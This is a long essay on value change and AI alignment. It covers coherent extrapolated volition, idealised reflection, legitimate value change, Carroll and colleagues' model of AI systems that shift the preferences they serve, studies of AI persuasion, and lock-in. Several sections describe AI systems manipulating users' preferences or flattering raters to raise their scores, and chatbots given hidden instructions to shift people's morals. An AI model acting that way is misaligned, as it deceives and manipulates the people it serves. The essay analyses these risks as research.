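Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him.

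Yudkowsky then extends this from one man's guess to the wishes of all humanity, by asking what people would want under several conditions:

- They know more, so they no longer make mistakes like Fred's.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but really he just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the wish to kill out of Fred's volition.
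- They have "grown up farther together". People change by living and arguing with each other, so the forecast shouldn't treat each person as if he made his decisions alone in a padded cell.

People's reflective wishes also govern the procedure. If Fred wouldn't want one of his desires to count, it doesn't count, and if humanity would prefer a different procedure, the AI should switch to that one.

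Such forecasts can go wrong in ways Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means nobody can predict what a person would want. Muddle means his wishes contradict each other, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the forecast wish to the person as he is now.

When people's wishes conflict, the AI weighs them by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It acts only where wishes largely agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make anyone eat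 more of them.

If the AI can't predict what people would want because humanity hasn't decided yet, it leaves the options open. If the forecasts are too chaotic to use, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down safely.

(Yudkowsky wrote that the essay was out of date within two days. He had come to worry that his rules about agreement could make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the central idea of doing what most existing people would predictably want under such conditions.)

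Yudkowsky expects even a good future to shock people at first, as in his example of Benjamin Franklin, so under this test the founders can't reject a future on their first reaction alone. Because he also doesn't want to trust the forecast blindly, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

He also warns against people using this idea on each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at such forecasts and too fond of running other people's lives. So Yudkowsky would not support a mayor of the valley who claimed, over the founders' protests, to be enforcing what they would really have wanted.

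### Which way of reflecting?

Fred's case is easy because there is a fact about which box holds the diamond. No such fact determines how much a community should care about its dead. Carlsmith argues that, without one, there are many ways to idealise a person and none is privileged.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with complete information, which would probably need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to him, and thinks creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process of becoming fully informed, but he can't tell whether that process would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

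Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. A reader it converts will think it opened his eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing. To decide what an altruist would want on reflection, we have to decide whether reflection includes reading the novel.

Three possible ways to choose the right procedure all have problems. Choosing the one that gives people all the facts still leaves them to decide how to weigh their conflicting desires. Choosing the one a person favours now may not work either, because he may be torn between several or favour one that he would regret. Choosing the one he would favour after idealisation is circular, because idealisation is itself a procedure, and a brainwasher could pass this test by teaching his victims to approve of brainwashing.

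The order in which someone reflects can also matter. Suppose a founder assigns a weight of 5 each to loyalty to the dead and relief from suffering. She plans to read the diaries of people who mourned for a year, and to talk to widows who took the drug. Each experience adds 2 to the weight of the value it supports, but only 1 if she currently ranks that value lower, because she understands new experiences partly in light of what she already cares about.

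| | Loyalty | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Diaries first, then widows | 7 | 6 |
| Widows first, then diaries | 6 | 7 |

She learns the same things in either order, but she ends up putting loyalty first in one case and relief first in the other. Going over everything again in the same order would widen the gap to 9 against 7.

A critic could call her discounting a bias, because if both experiences counted in full, she would end with 7 for each value, whatever the order. But reading a diary in light of what one cares about can also be part of understanding it. The critic has to choose between these views before the reflection can begin.

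Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. Its possible results may have a lot in common, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. He suggests treating these imagined selves as advisers and accepting that he has to choose which of them to trust. That seems reasonable for one person, but it would help the founders less. They want to know whether their objection would survive reflection, and the answer may depend on which book they read first.

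### Would different people end up agreeing?

Yudkowsky's proposal also requires that what different people would want on reflection overlap a good deal. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, an online post, argues that more reflection may mean less overlap. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may be equally pleasant neighbours but will vote differently, and if each could redesign the universe, the others might find the result hellish. The post recommends first finding out what people agree on and extrapolating only from that. This would make agreement easier, but a value that mattered intensely to only one group might be excluded at the start.

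*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, argues that the great deal people already agree about is weak evidence that they would still agree after long reflection. The title refers to two ways in which people with different values might reach a very good future.

People now agree on goods such as health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, they could pursue their final aims more directly. Someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which would have little point for someone who wanted as many of their desires as possible to come true.

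People also have reasons to conform, so their agreement with a change in values may reflect who had the power to insist on it. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two walkers who set off from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, the gap grows from less than 2 metres to about 17 miles.

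We also can't simply assume that the moral progress of the past few centuries will continue. Our values come from the history we are judging, so naturally we approve of where it led. Much of that progress happened because mistreated people spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, the valley's fifth generation doesn't complain, and people might design digital minds that never do.

The strongest reply is that reflection may lead people to converge on similar values. People who reflect often reach conclusions they could have defended to their earlier selves, and they tend to move towards the views of others who have thought longer about a question. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar eyes because both needed to see. Perhaps beings who live together and argue about how to treat each other also tend to find similar answers.

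This could be right, and if it is, people can start with different values and still end up agreeing. Forethought's essay recommends acting mostly on the assumption that there is broad convergence, because our efforts would achieve more if there is. But the people we see persuading each other usually share a culture, so conformity could explain much of the pattern. The reply is also more convincing for rules against theft, which nearly every society needs, than for how long to mourn.

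People who never agree may still compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group building its ideal society in the Milky Way while another takes the remaining galaxies. In the valley, the groups could live in separate villages. Compromise is harder when both groups want the same thing for incompatible purposes, as when two religions each want every temple for their own god.

### Judging how the change came about

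We could judge value change by the process that produces it, without predicting anyone's final values. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that people's values change and that only some of these changes are legitimate. Her practical concern is that AI systems might cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

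Ammann describes Daniel, who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend hears something in the music he is missing. He spends weeks listening closely and eventually loves it as she does. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but in a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Since both end up with the same harmless taste, whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it.

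For Ammann, the main difference is self-determination. Daniel chose to explore jazz, and he could have slowed down, stopped or changed course at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then weakened her ability to direct what was happening to her.

This explains why manipulation is a fault even when it leaves someone with good values. It damages the judgement they would need to object. One warning sign is that the method would have worked with any message. For example, the cult could probably have taught Elsa to hate jazz. But Carlsmith points out that this sign isn't reliable. Children become attached to whatever town they grow up in without being manipulated, and some manipulative messages might work only because of their content.

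Many cases fall in between. In Ammann's example, Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site keeps recommending clips about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for a new passion, and the site's owners may profit from making people watch compulsively.

A change in what someone cares about can be legitimate even when reasoning doesn't cause it. Suppose a woman with severe depression no longer cares about her friends or about painting. She asks for an antidepressant, understands what it may do, and after two months cares about both again. The drug acts directly on her brain, as the cult's drugs did on Elsa's, but she chose it and can stop under her doctor's supervision. It also restores some of the control over her life that she lost to the illness.

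If she had been too ill to ask, and her family had arranged the treatment, she wouldn't have determined the change herself. We could still approve of it because she has more control afterwards. That seems right for her, but it would be dangerous as a general rule, because cults also claim to set their members free. It would help to check whether she can still take criticism of the treatment seriously. If a friend tells her that she has become cold towards other people's troubles, and she can no longer see why that might matter, her freedom to stop taking the drug isn't worth much.

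Upbringing is a harder test because no child chooses it. Ammann intends her account as a starting point and wants to try it out on parenting and education. If legitimate value change required self-determination beforehand, every upbringing would fail, as it would fail a test of consent. A better test is whether the child can later examine what she learned and change her mind. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to favour a strong police force because it keeps the peace. Parents can encourage either view and still leave her able to reach the other, but if they teach her that doubt is wicked, she will find it much harder to do so.

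Suppose a heavy drinker considers an operation that will permanently remove his craving. He thinks about it for a year, has the operation, and is glad for the rest of his life. He can't change course afterwards, so the change looks illegitimate on a strict reading of Ammann's criterion. One critic of her account compares such cases to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous.

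Ammann takes this point seriously, but she doesn't want to rely on what an idealised self would approve of, partly because a person may have several idealised selves who disagree. She accepts that her test will exclude some good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow let each person back out.

The strict reading seems too strict for the drinker, since Daniel can't decide to stop loving jazz either. Daniel could have given up along the way, and the drinker could have cancelled the operation on any day of that year. Their chance to influence the change before it was complete is what counts. The peace button is different because most of the people it changed would never have had that chance.

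### Where the tests would stop a path of accepted steps

In the earlier example, people moved towards a calmer life ten times, 5 units at a time. They liked each move, scoring it at +2.5, but at the start they would have scored the whole journey at −200. Suppose we apply the reflective test before each move, using the values people hold by then. If they consider only the next move, all ten pass, because better reasoning about one move doesn't show them where the whole journey ends.

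If knowing more includes knowing the whole path, the founders would refuse even the first move. If people might instead stop after one move, a founder should accept it only if the chance of going all the way is below about 1.2%, since

2.5 × (1 − p) − 200 × p

is positive only when p is smaller than that. The founders aren't the only ones who would object. Anyone about to make one of the first eight moves would score the rest of the journey below zero. Even before the eighth, with 15 units to go, the score is 15 − 22.5 = −7.5.

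So the reflective test could stop this path at its first step, without giving the founders' values any priority over later ones. But this requires a reliable forecast over several generations, and people must still rate the path the same way after reflecting. If nobody can predict where the path leads, Yudkowsky's approach is to keep options open, which might mean leaving some villages as they are. If the founders decide on reflection that calm is worth more than they assumed, the test might not reject any step.

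All ten moves would pass the process test, regardless of where people end up, as long as they chose each one freely and could have turned back.

In the valley, the widows' treatment passes the process test because they asked for it and could stop. Their children grew up with shorter mourning but could still argue about it in the assembly. With the stronger dose, people stop attending the assembly. Each person can still stop taking the drug, so the stronger dose would also pass a test applied only to individuals. But the community is losing the place where its members could notice that something has gone wrong and change course together. If self-determination applies to communities as well as individuals, the stronger dose fails the test.

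The change could also fail the reflective test at the same point, if someone applied the test before people took the stronger dose. People still valued their assembly then, and they would have learned from an honest forecast that they were about to lose it. A generation later, the same forecast would have troubled hardly anyone.

Suppose instead that they had refused the stronger dose, kept their assembly, and argued for fifty years before deciding to give up funerals. Under the process test, the founders would have no grounds for complaint. To object, the founders would have to show both that their own values survive reflection and that those values should count against the considered choice of people who had heard their case.

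## AI systems that serve preferences while changing them

An AI system built to satisfy people's preferences can do so by giving them what they want or by changing their preferences to match what they already have. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its makers trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging good habits. In that case, it ignores her original request, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

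An AI system can learn to change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and a score based only on satisfaction is the same whether the system meets people's preferences or changes them to be easier to meet. A system told to keep the valley's widows satisfied would succeed much faster by giving them the grief drug than by providing a year of company.

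### A model of changing preferences

Computer scientists often describe a system's task as a sequence of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and a reward function scores the result. The system tries to get the highest total score. In the standard version, called a Markov decision process, the reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that people's preferences never change.

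Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Alongside the state of the world, s, their model tracks the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she scores an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. When the system takes an action a, the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

So one action can change both what happens and how the person scores it.

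In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. In his original state, Bob scores each step with conspiracy content at −100 and each step without it at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at +100 and −100, respectively. Each version of Bob scores every step, including those when he would be the other version.

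Suppose that each step is a day, that Bob starts in his original state, and that the system runs for ten days.

| Whose scores count | Conspiracy content every day | No conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's | −1,000 | 100 |
| Those Bob has on each day | 800 | 100 |
| Those Bob has at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| The convert's | 1,000 | −1,000 |

In the second row, the original Bob scores the first day at −100, and the converted Bob scores each of the other nine days at +100. The two versions of Bob disagree about which plan is best, and the model has no rule for choosing whose judgment to follow.

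### Which preferences should the system serve?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores they use. The simplest uses a person's initial preferences throughout. This protects the original Bob. But if the system first learned Bob's scores after his conversion, it would keep him converted, and would convert him again if he happened to change back. They call this reward lock-in, and it is a small-scale version of lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again might not help, because the convert would say he wants to stay as he is.

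Serving initial preferences can also change a person. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized only for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Another option is to judge each day by the preferences the person has on that day. A system following this rule converts Bob whenever it runs for three days or more, even though the rule sounds respectful. Over two days, conversion scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, while over three days the scores are 100 and 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average score would then be higher than it could ever be without it. They think recommender systems trained to maximise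 clicks over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Judging everything by final preferences gives a system even more freedom, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts. The system would convert him even if it ran for only one day. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters or misleads a rater may then score better than an honest one. They stress that these comparisons with real systems are simplified.

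Limiting how far ahead a system plans would help in some cases. A system that planned only one day ahead would leave the original Bob alone, though it would keep showing conspiracy theories to the convert. But clickbait can raise a user's satisfaction today and reduce her trust later, so a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to show it. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for this reason.

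The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. If several plans pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the original Bob counts every day of conspiracy content as a loss.

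This rule avoids unwanted influence, but it lets the system do almost nothing wherever a person's possible selves disagree. It also favours whatever would happen without the system. If we treat the valley's generations as versions of one person, the system could not introduce the grief drug, because the founders would object, or take it away, because the fifth generation would object.

### The same numbers with a different story

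Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's example with Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. If she exercises, she becomes energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people who would protect Bob from conversion would let the trainer nudge Diana. Others might call nudging Diana paternalistic. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently needs information that the scores don't contain, perhaps whether the change would be legitimate.

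A defender of judging each day by that day's preferences could say the numbers in Bob's case are wrong. If the original Bob dreads conversion, he should score the first day lower than −100. Over ten days, any score below −800 would protect him. But the convert could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Even honest scores may not be comparable, since comparing two selves on one scale is as hard here as it was for the woman deciding whether to become a parent.

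These examples are tiny, and they assume that the system knows every version's preferences and how its actions would change them, all of which real systems would have to estimate. The assumption strengthens the argument, though, because it means better information about Bob's preferences wouldn't settle which version of him to serve.

### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Perhaps AI systems shouldn't aim at preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often differently in different situations, and may have values that they can't or won't trade off against each other. A single score misses much of this. Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. Once a person's preferences change or conflict,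 it is no longer clear what it means for an AI system to match them.

Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and systems with other jobs should follow other standards. Everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. This would produce many systems with different rules rather than one powerful system that adds up the preferences of all humanity.

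This handles some cases well. A good dietitian doesn't talk a client out of caring about her health in order to get a better review, and we can say so without deciding which Alice is the real one. Roles might also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A trainer's job includes nudging reluctant clients, at least if they hired it for that, while a news service has no similar licence to turn its readers into conspiracy theorists.

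But people negotiate standards using the values they have at the time. The valley's fifth generation might agree that a good assistant calms its users down and steers them away from arguments. A written standard that people have to renegotiate probably changes more slowly than their daily preferences, which is an advantage. It can still change along with a society's values, including when AI systems have helped to change those values.

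### Following values that the system helps to shape

AI systems could create a feedback loop by shaping the values they serve. Suppose they sincerely try to do what people value, but also teach children, advise governments, choose what people read and help people alter their own minds. People's values would then partly result from what the systems had done, so following those values faithfully would not keep them from changing.

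Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community's values are a point on a line, starting at 0. Each year an AI system measures them, always errs by half a unit in the same direction, and acts on the result. If people's values were fixed, the error would stay at half a unit. But if people get used to what the system provides and move a fifth of the way towards it each year, their values shift by 0.1 units a year, or 10 units over a century. An inspector who checked the system in any one year would find it only half a unit from what people wanted, and might reasonably call it well aligned.

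Errors in random directions do less damage. If the typical error is one unit and people again move a fifth of the way, the typical distance after a century is 0.2 × √100 = 2 units. This distance still keeps growing, because a fifth of each error becomes part of what the system measures next.

The system could try to escape the loop by aiming at the values people would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues include an objective of this kind. A system with this objective could not help people improve on the values they would have reached alone. The objective would also become hard to apply once AI systems ran much of a society, since nobody could say what that society would have been like without them. The systems could not avoid influencing people either, because even a good answer to a question can change what the person who asked cares about.

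How much a real loop would change people's values depends partly on whether anything else keeps those values stable, and partly on how varied the systems are. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, so the loop is more worrying if most people rely on a few systems with the same leanings.

### Changes in opinions and behaviour

Since the two 2024 papers, several groups have measured how much AI systems influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included leading competitive debaters, who chose the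 issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

People who talked to the debaters moved 8.3 points further towards the proposal than people who chatted about something unrelated. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Someone who changes her mind because of true claims has corrected a belief, but these participants had little way of knowing whether they had done so.

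Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. (The researchers had not registered their plan for this follow-up in advance, as they had for the main experiments.)

In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers by about 7. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

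*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing a real petition, in a study of 14,779 British adults. But a person can act differently without changing her values. The AI fundraiser gave people concrete facts about what small gifts achieve, and those facts alone could have led someone who already cared about children to give more.

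People can also resist an AI system's influence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that framed arguments in terms of political values. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, but the conversations suggested that people with more extreme views could become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

Small lasting effects could still matter if they add up. If every conversation caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points, ten that pushed in the same direction would cause a shift of 19. But the tenth might add little to the first nine, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

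### Changes in values

Evidence about values themselves is thinner. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their ratings, and four with a neutral one. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, among 26 people.

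The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, so it nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Random variation in people's answers could produce a similar pattern, since someone who gives an unusually high rating once will tend to give a lower one next time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the neutral conversations are a weak check because ratings there started near the middle on average. The chatbot also had only a limited and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers. A participant might have become more lenient about one case of favouritism while caring about fairness as much as before.

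Most of these experiments used systems instructed to persuade, whereas people usually turn to an assistant for help. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. In each of three rounds, 200 adults read about a dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing in the second round, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner. The others read a fixed reply that combined answers from all three models.

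The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards what the study calls personal focus. They may have brought certain values to mind without changing how much people cared about them in the long run. The comparison group also read advice written by AI, so the experiment isolates the effect of conversation and could miss any effect that AI advice has with or without conversation.

None of these studies could detect lasting changes in values. To do that, researchers would have to randomly give assistants to some people and not others, then interview both groups for years. They would need to ask about broad priorities as well as particular policies or cases, and to allow for mistakes in people's answers.

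In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined real use on a much larger scale, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to hand over their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though rates were higher in personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, the assistant labelled people in users' lives "toxic" or wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me".

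Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such effects, since it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript whether someone's values have changed. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations where that potential was moderate or severe. People may simply like to defer to someone else on hard questions. Even so, developers who train assistants on users' immediate approval could end up rewarding the assistants for making judgements that users would otherwise have made themselves.

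## Ways to limit value change without freezing it

Before the first of the ten moves towards calm, people score a single move of 5 units at +2.5, not moving at 0 and all ten moves at −200. They would most like to move once and then stop. But each time they get used to a new point, they will score the next move of 5 at +2.5 too. People who foresee this will refuse the first move and miss an improvement they wanted.

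A binding promise to stop at 5 would solve the problem. It is worth 2.5 units to people who would otherwise stay put, and 202.5 to people who would otherwise make all ten moves without thinking.

The promise would have to be extremely reliable, because the first move is worth making only if the chance of reaching the last step is below about 1.2%. Suppose that each of the next nine generations could scrap the limit, and that scrapping it would lead to the last step. Each generation would then have to be about 99.86% likely to keep the limit. If each had even a 1% chance of scrapping it, the limit would fail about 9% of the time, and the first move would score about −15. This gives people who fear a long path a reason to want permanent rules rather than merely durable ones.

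### Whom the promise binds

The limit would hardly affect the founders, since they don't want to go past 5 anyway. It would bind the people who come after them, who would have to give up a move they score at +2.5. Parfit's young Russian bound himself when he signed away his estates, whereas most of the people the founders would bind don't exist yet.

Those people would also want a limit, but they would set it at 10. If each generation can shift the limit by one move and then declare it final, the valley still ends up at 50.

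Yet people at 5 have their own reason to fear the far end. It is 45 units away, and they score the move there at 45 − 202.5 = −157.5. If they believed that breaking the founders' limit would lead all the way there, they would keep the limit voluntarily. A limit could therefore last without anyone to enforce it if people, unlike those in the valley, looked far enough ahead to see where the path leads and doubted that a new limit would hold any better than the old one.

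### How a choice could last almost for ever

Rulers have often tried to bind the distant future, with little success. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains why: rulers die, can't precisely determine the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their death. He thinks new technology could remove all these limits.

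For example, a dominant world power that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) to understand and enforce it, and make all military and police robots obey that AGI. It could store copies of the AGI in many places in case someone destroys one. As the working AIs learn and change, the original AGI could check that they still have the same goals, much as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant.

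Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind into computers and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Other people could make their values last by designing their successors to share them, or by altering their own minds, as a zealot might do to make himself unable to doubt his religion.

At the same time, fewer things would upset such plans. Inventions would stop disrupting society once there was little left to invent, and a single world power would have no rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

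Nobody would need all of this technology at the start. A world government that could secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because an immortal dictator could change course but might not. The term refers to effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse.

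MacAskill suggests that history could settle even if it has never stood still for long. He compares it to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly until it settles in a slot. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of our uncertainty about how well the future goes, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

That figure is a personal judgement, and it assumes that AGI will arrive soon and speed up technology enormously. The enforcement scheme also requires an AGI that reliably keeps the goals its makers gave it, which nobody yet knows how to build. But even without a precise probability, the founders can see that a promise to stop at 5 could one day become unbreakable, which would be disastrous if the promise were a mistake.

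### The options

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lock-in | Any change to the locked values | Mistakes become permanent too | Nobody |
| Slow or supermajority change | Sudden changes, and changes with narrow support | Improvements come late or not at all | A large or patient majority |
| Reversible trials | Changes that people soon regret | Slow effects go unnoticed | The people in the trial, if they still want to |
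| Separate communities | The loss of a way of life everywhere at once | Some members may be trapped | Each community, for itself |
| Long reflection | Hasty steps that nobody can reverse | A very long wait | Whoever enforces the wait |
| Small protected core | The loss of a few essentials | People must agree on the essentials | Nobody, or a very large majority |

We can test how each safeguard would work when the people in charge are wrong by asking whether it would have blocked the abolition of slavery. The test is useful because the founders naturally imagine these safeguards protecting good values.

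### Permanent rules and slow ones

Permanent lock-in could easily have blocked abolition. In March 1861, the US Congress sent the states an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in a state. Too few states ratified it, and the Civil War made it moot. If it had been ratified and an incorruptible AGI had enforced it, it might still be in force.

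Supermajority rules nearly had the same effect. Three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment to the US Constitution, and in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33. If all 15 had refused to ratify, abolishing slavery by amendment would have required a union of at least 60 states, more than there are today. It took the Civil War to get enough states to ratify abolition.

Slow change would have led to abolition eventually, but with terrible harm to the people who stayed enslaved in the meantime. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 freed the children of enslaved women only when they turned 28, and it left people who were already enslaved in bondage for life.

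Slowing change doesn't reliably stop drift either. If the valley's values follow a random walk but take a step every fourth generation instead of every generation, they are typically 5 units from their start after a hundred generations rather than 10 units. The typical distance still reaches 10 units after four hundred generations. Delay helps only if people use the time to notice how their values are changing.

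Giving rules an expiry date is one way to make people reexamine them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". If fast AIs made history move many times faster than usual, the deadline could depend on the amount of computing done instead of the calendar.

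Temporary rules can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later.

An expiry date protects later generations from the founders' mistakes, but it can't keep the valley at 5, because a generation that wants to move to 10 only has to let the rule lapse. The expiry date does force that generation to decide openly, whereas the valley's people drifted.

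### Trials and separate communities

A trial works well when people dislike the result quickly, or when they can compare it with life before. It works badly on the path towards calm, because people who have got used to the new point always score a step back at −7.5. The founders could improve the trial by writing down beforehand what would count as failure, such as an assembly that fewer than half the adults attend. Later people might ignore that test, but they would know they were doing so.

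Trials wouldn't have blocked abolition, and a few successful ones might have reassured people who predicted ruin. But if abolition could be reversed, the people it freed could be enslaved again, as happened when Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 after France had ended it in its colonies in 1794.

Separate communities can also protect a value, because some may keep it when others give it up. Suppose that each of five villages has an 80% chance of giving up mourning over the next century. If they change independently, the chance that all five give it up is about 33%. If they all copy one another, it is 80%. So the villages have to be separate enough to make different mistakes, but those that still mourn need enough contact with the others for someone to learn the practice from them.

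Leaving communities alone can also leave people unprotected from their neighbours. Slaveholders defended slavery as the business of their own states, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made officials in free states help return people who had escaped. A right to leave would have undermined slavery quickly, but only if outsiders had been willing to enforce that right.

### Communities that shut out the world

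AI might make separation so easy that communities stop changing altogether. This could happen in a world where AI systems do roughly what people ask, nobody has used them to seize power, everyone has a comfortable income, and no government decides how far an AI may help people protect their beliefs.

The outside world might then seem more dangerous, with good reason. Con artists mostly study rich people today, because studying anyone takes time. Once AI labour is cheap, it could be profitable to compile a file on everyone and work out what would win each person over. AI could also produce entertainment, slogans and new social movements much faster than people can. Parents could reasonably want to shield their children from all this.

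They would also find it much easier. A strict religious community now has to vet books, friends and schools, and its children may struggle to find work outside. An AI could write thousands of gripping novels that suit the community's values, teach mathematics well without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If nobody needed a job, growing up in isolation would no longer leave these children poor.

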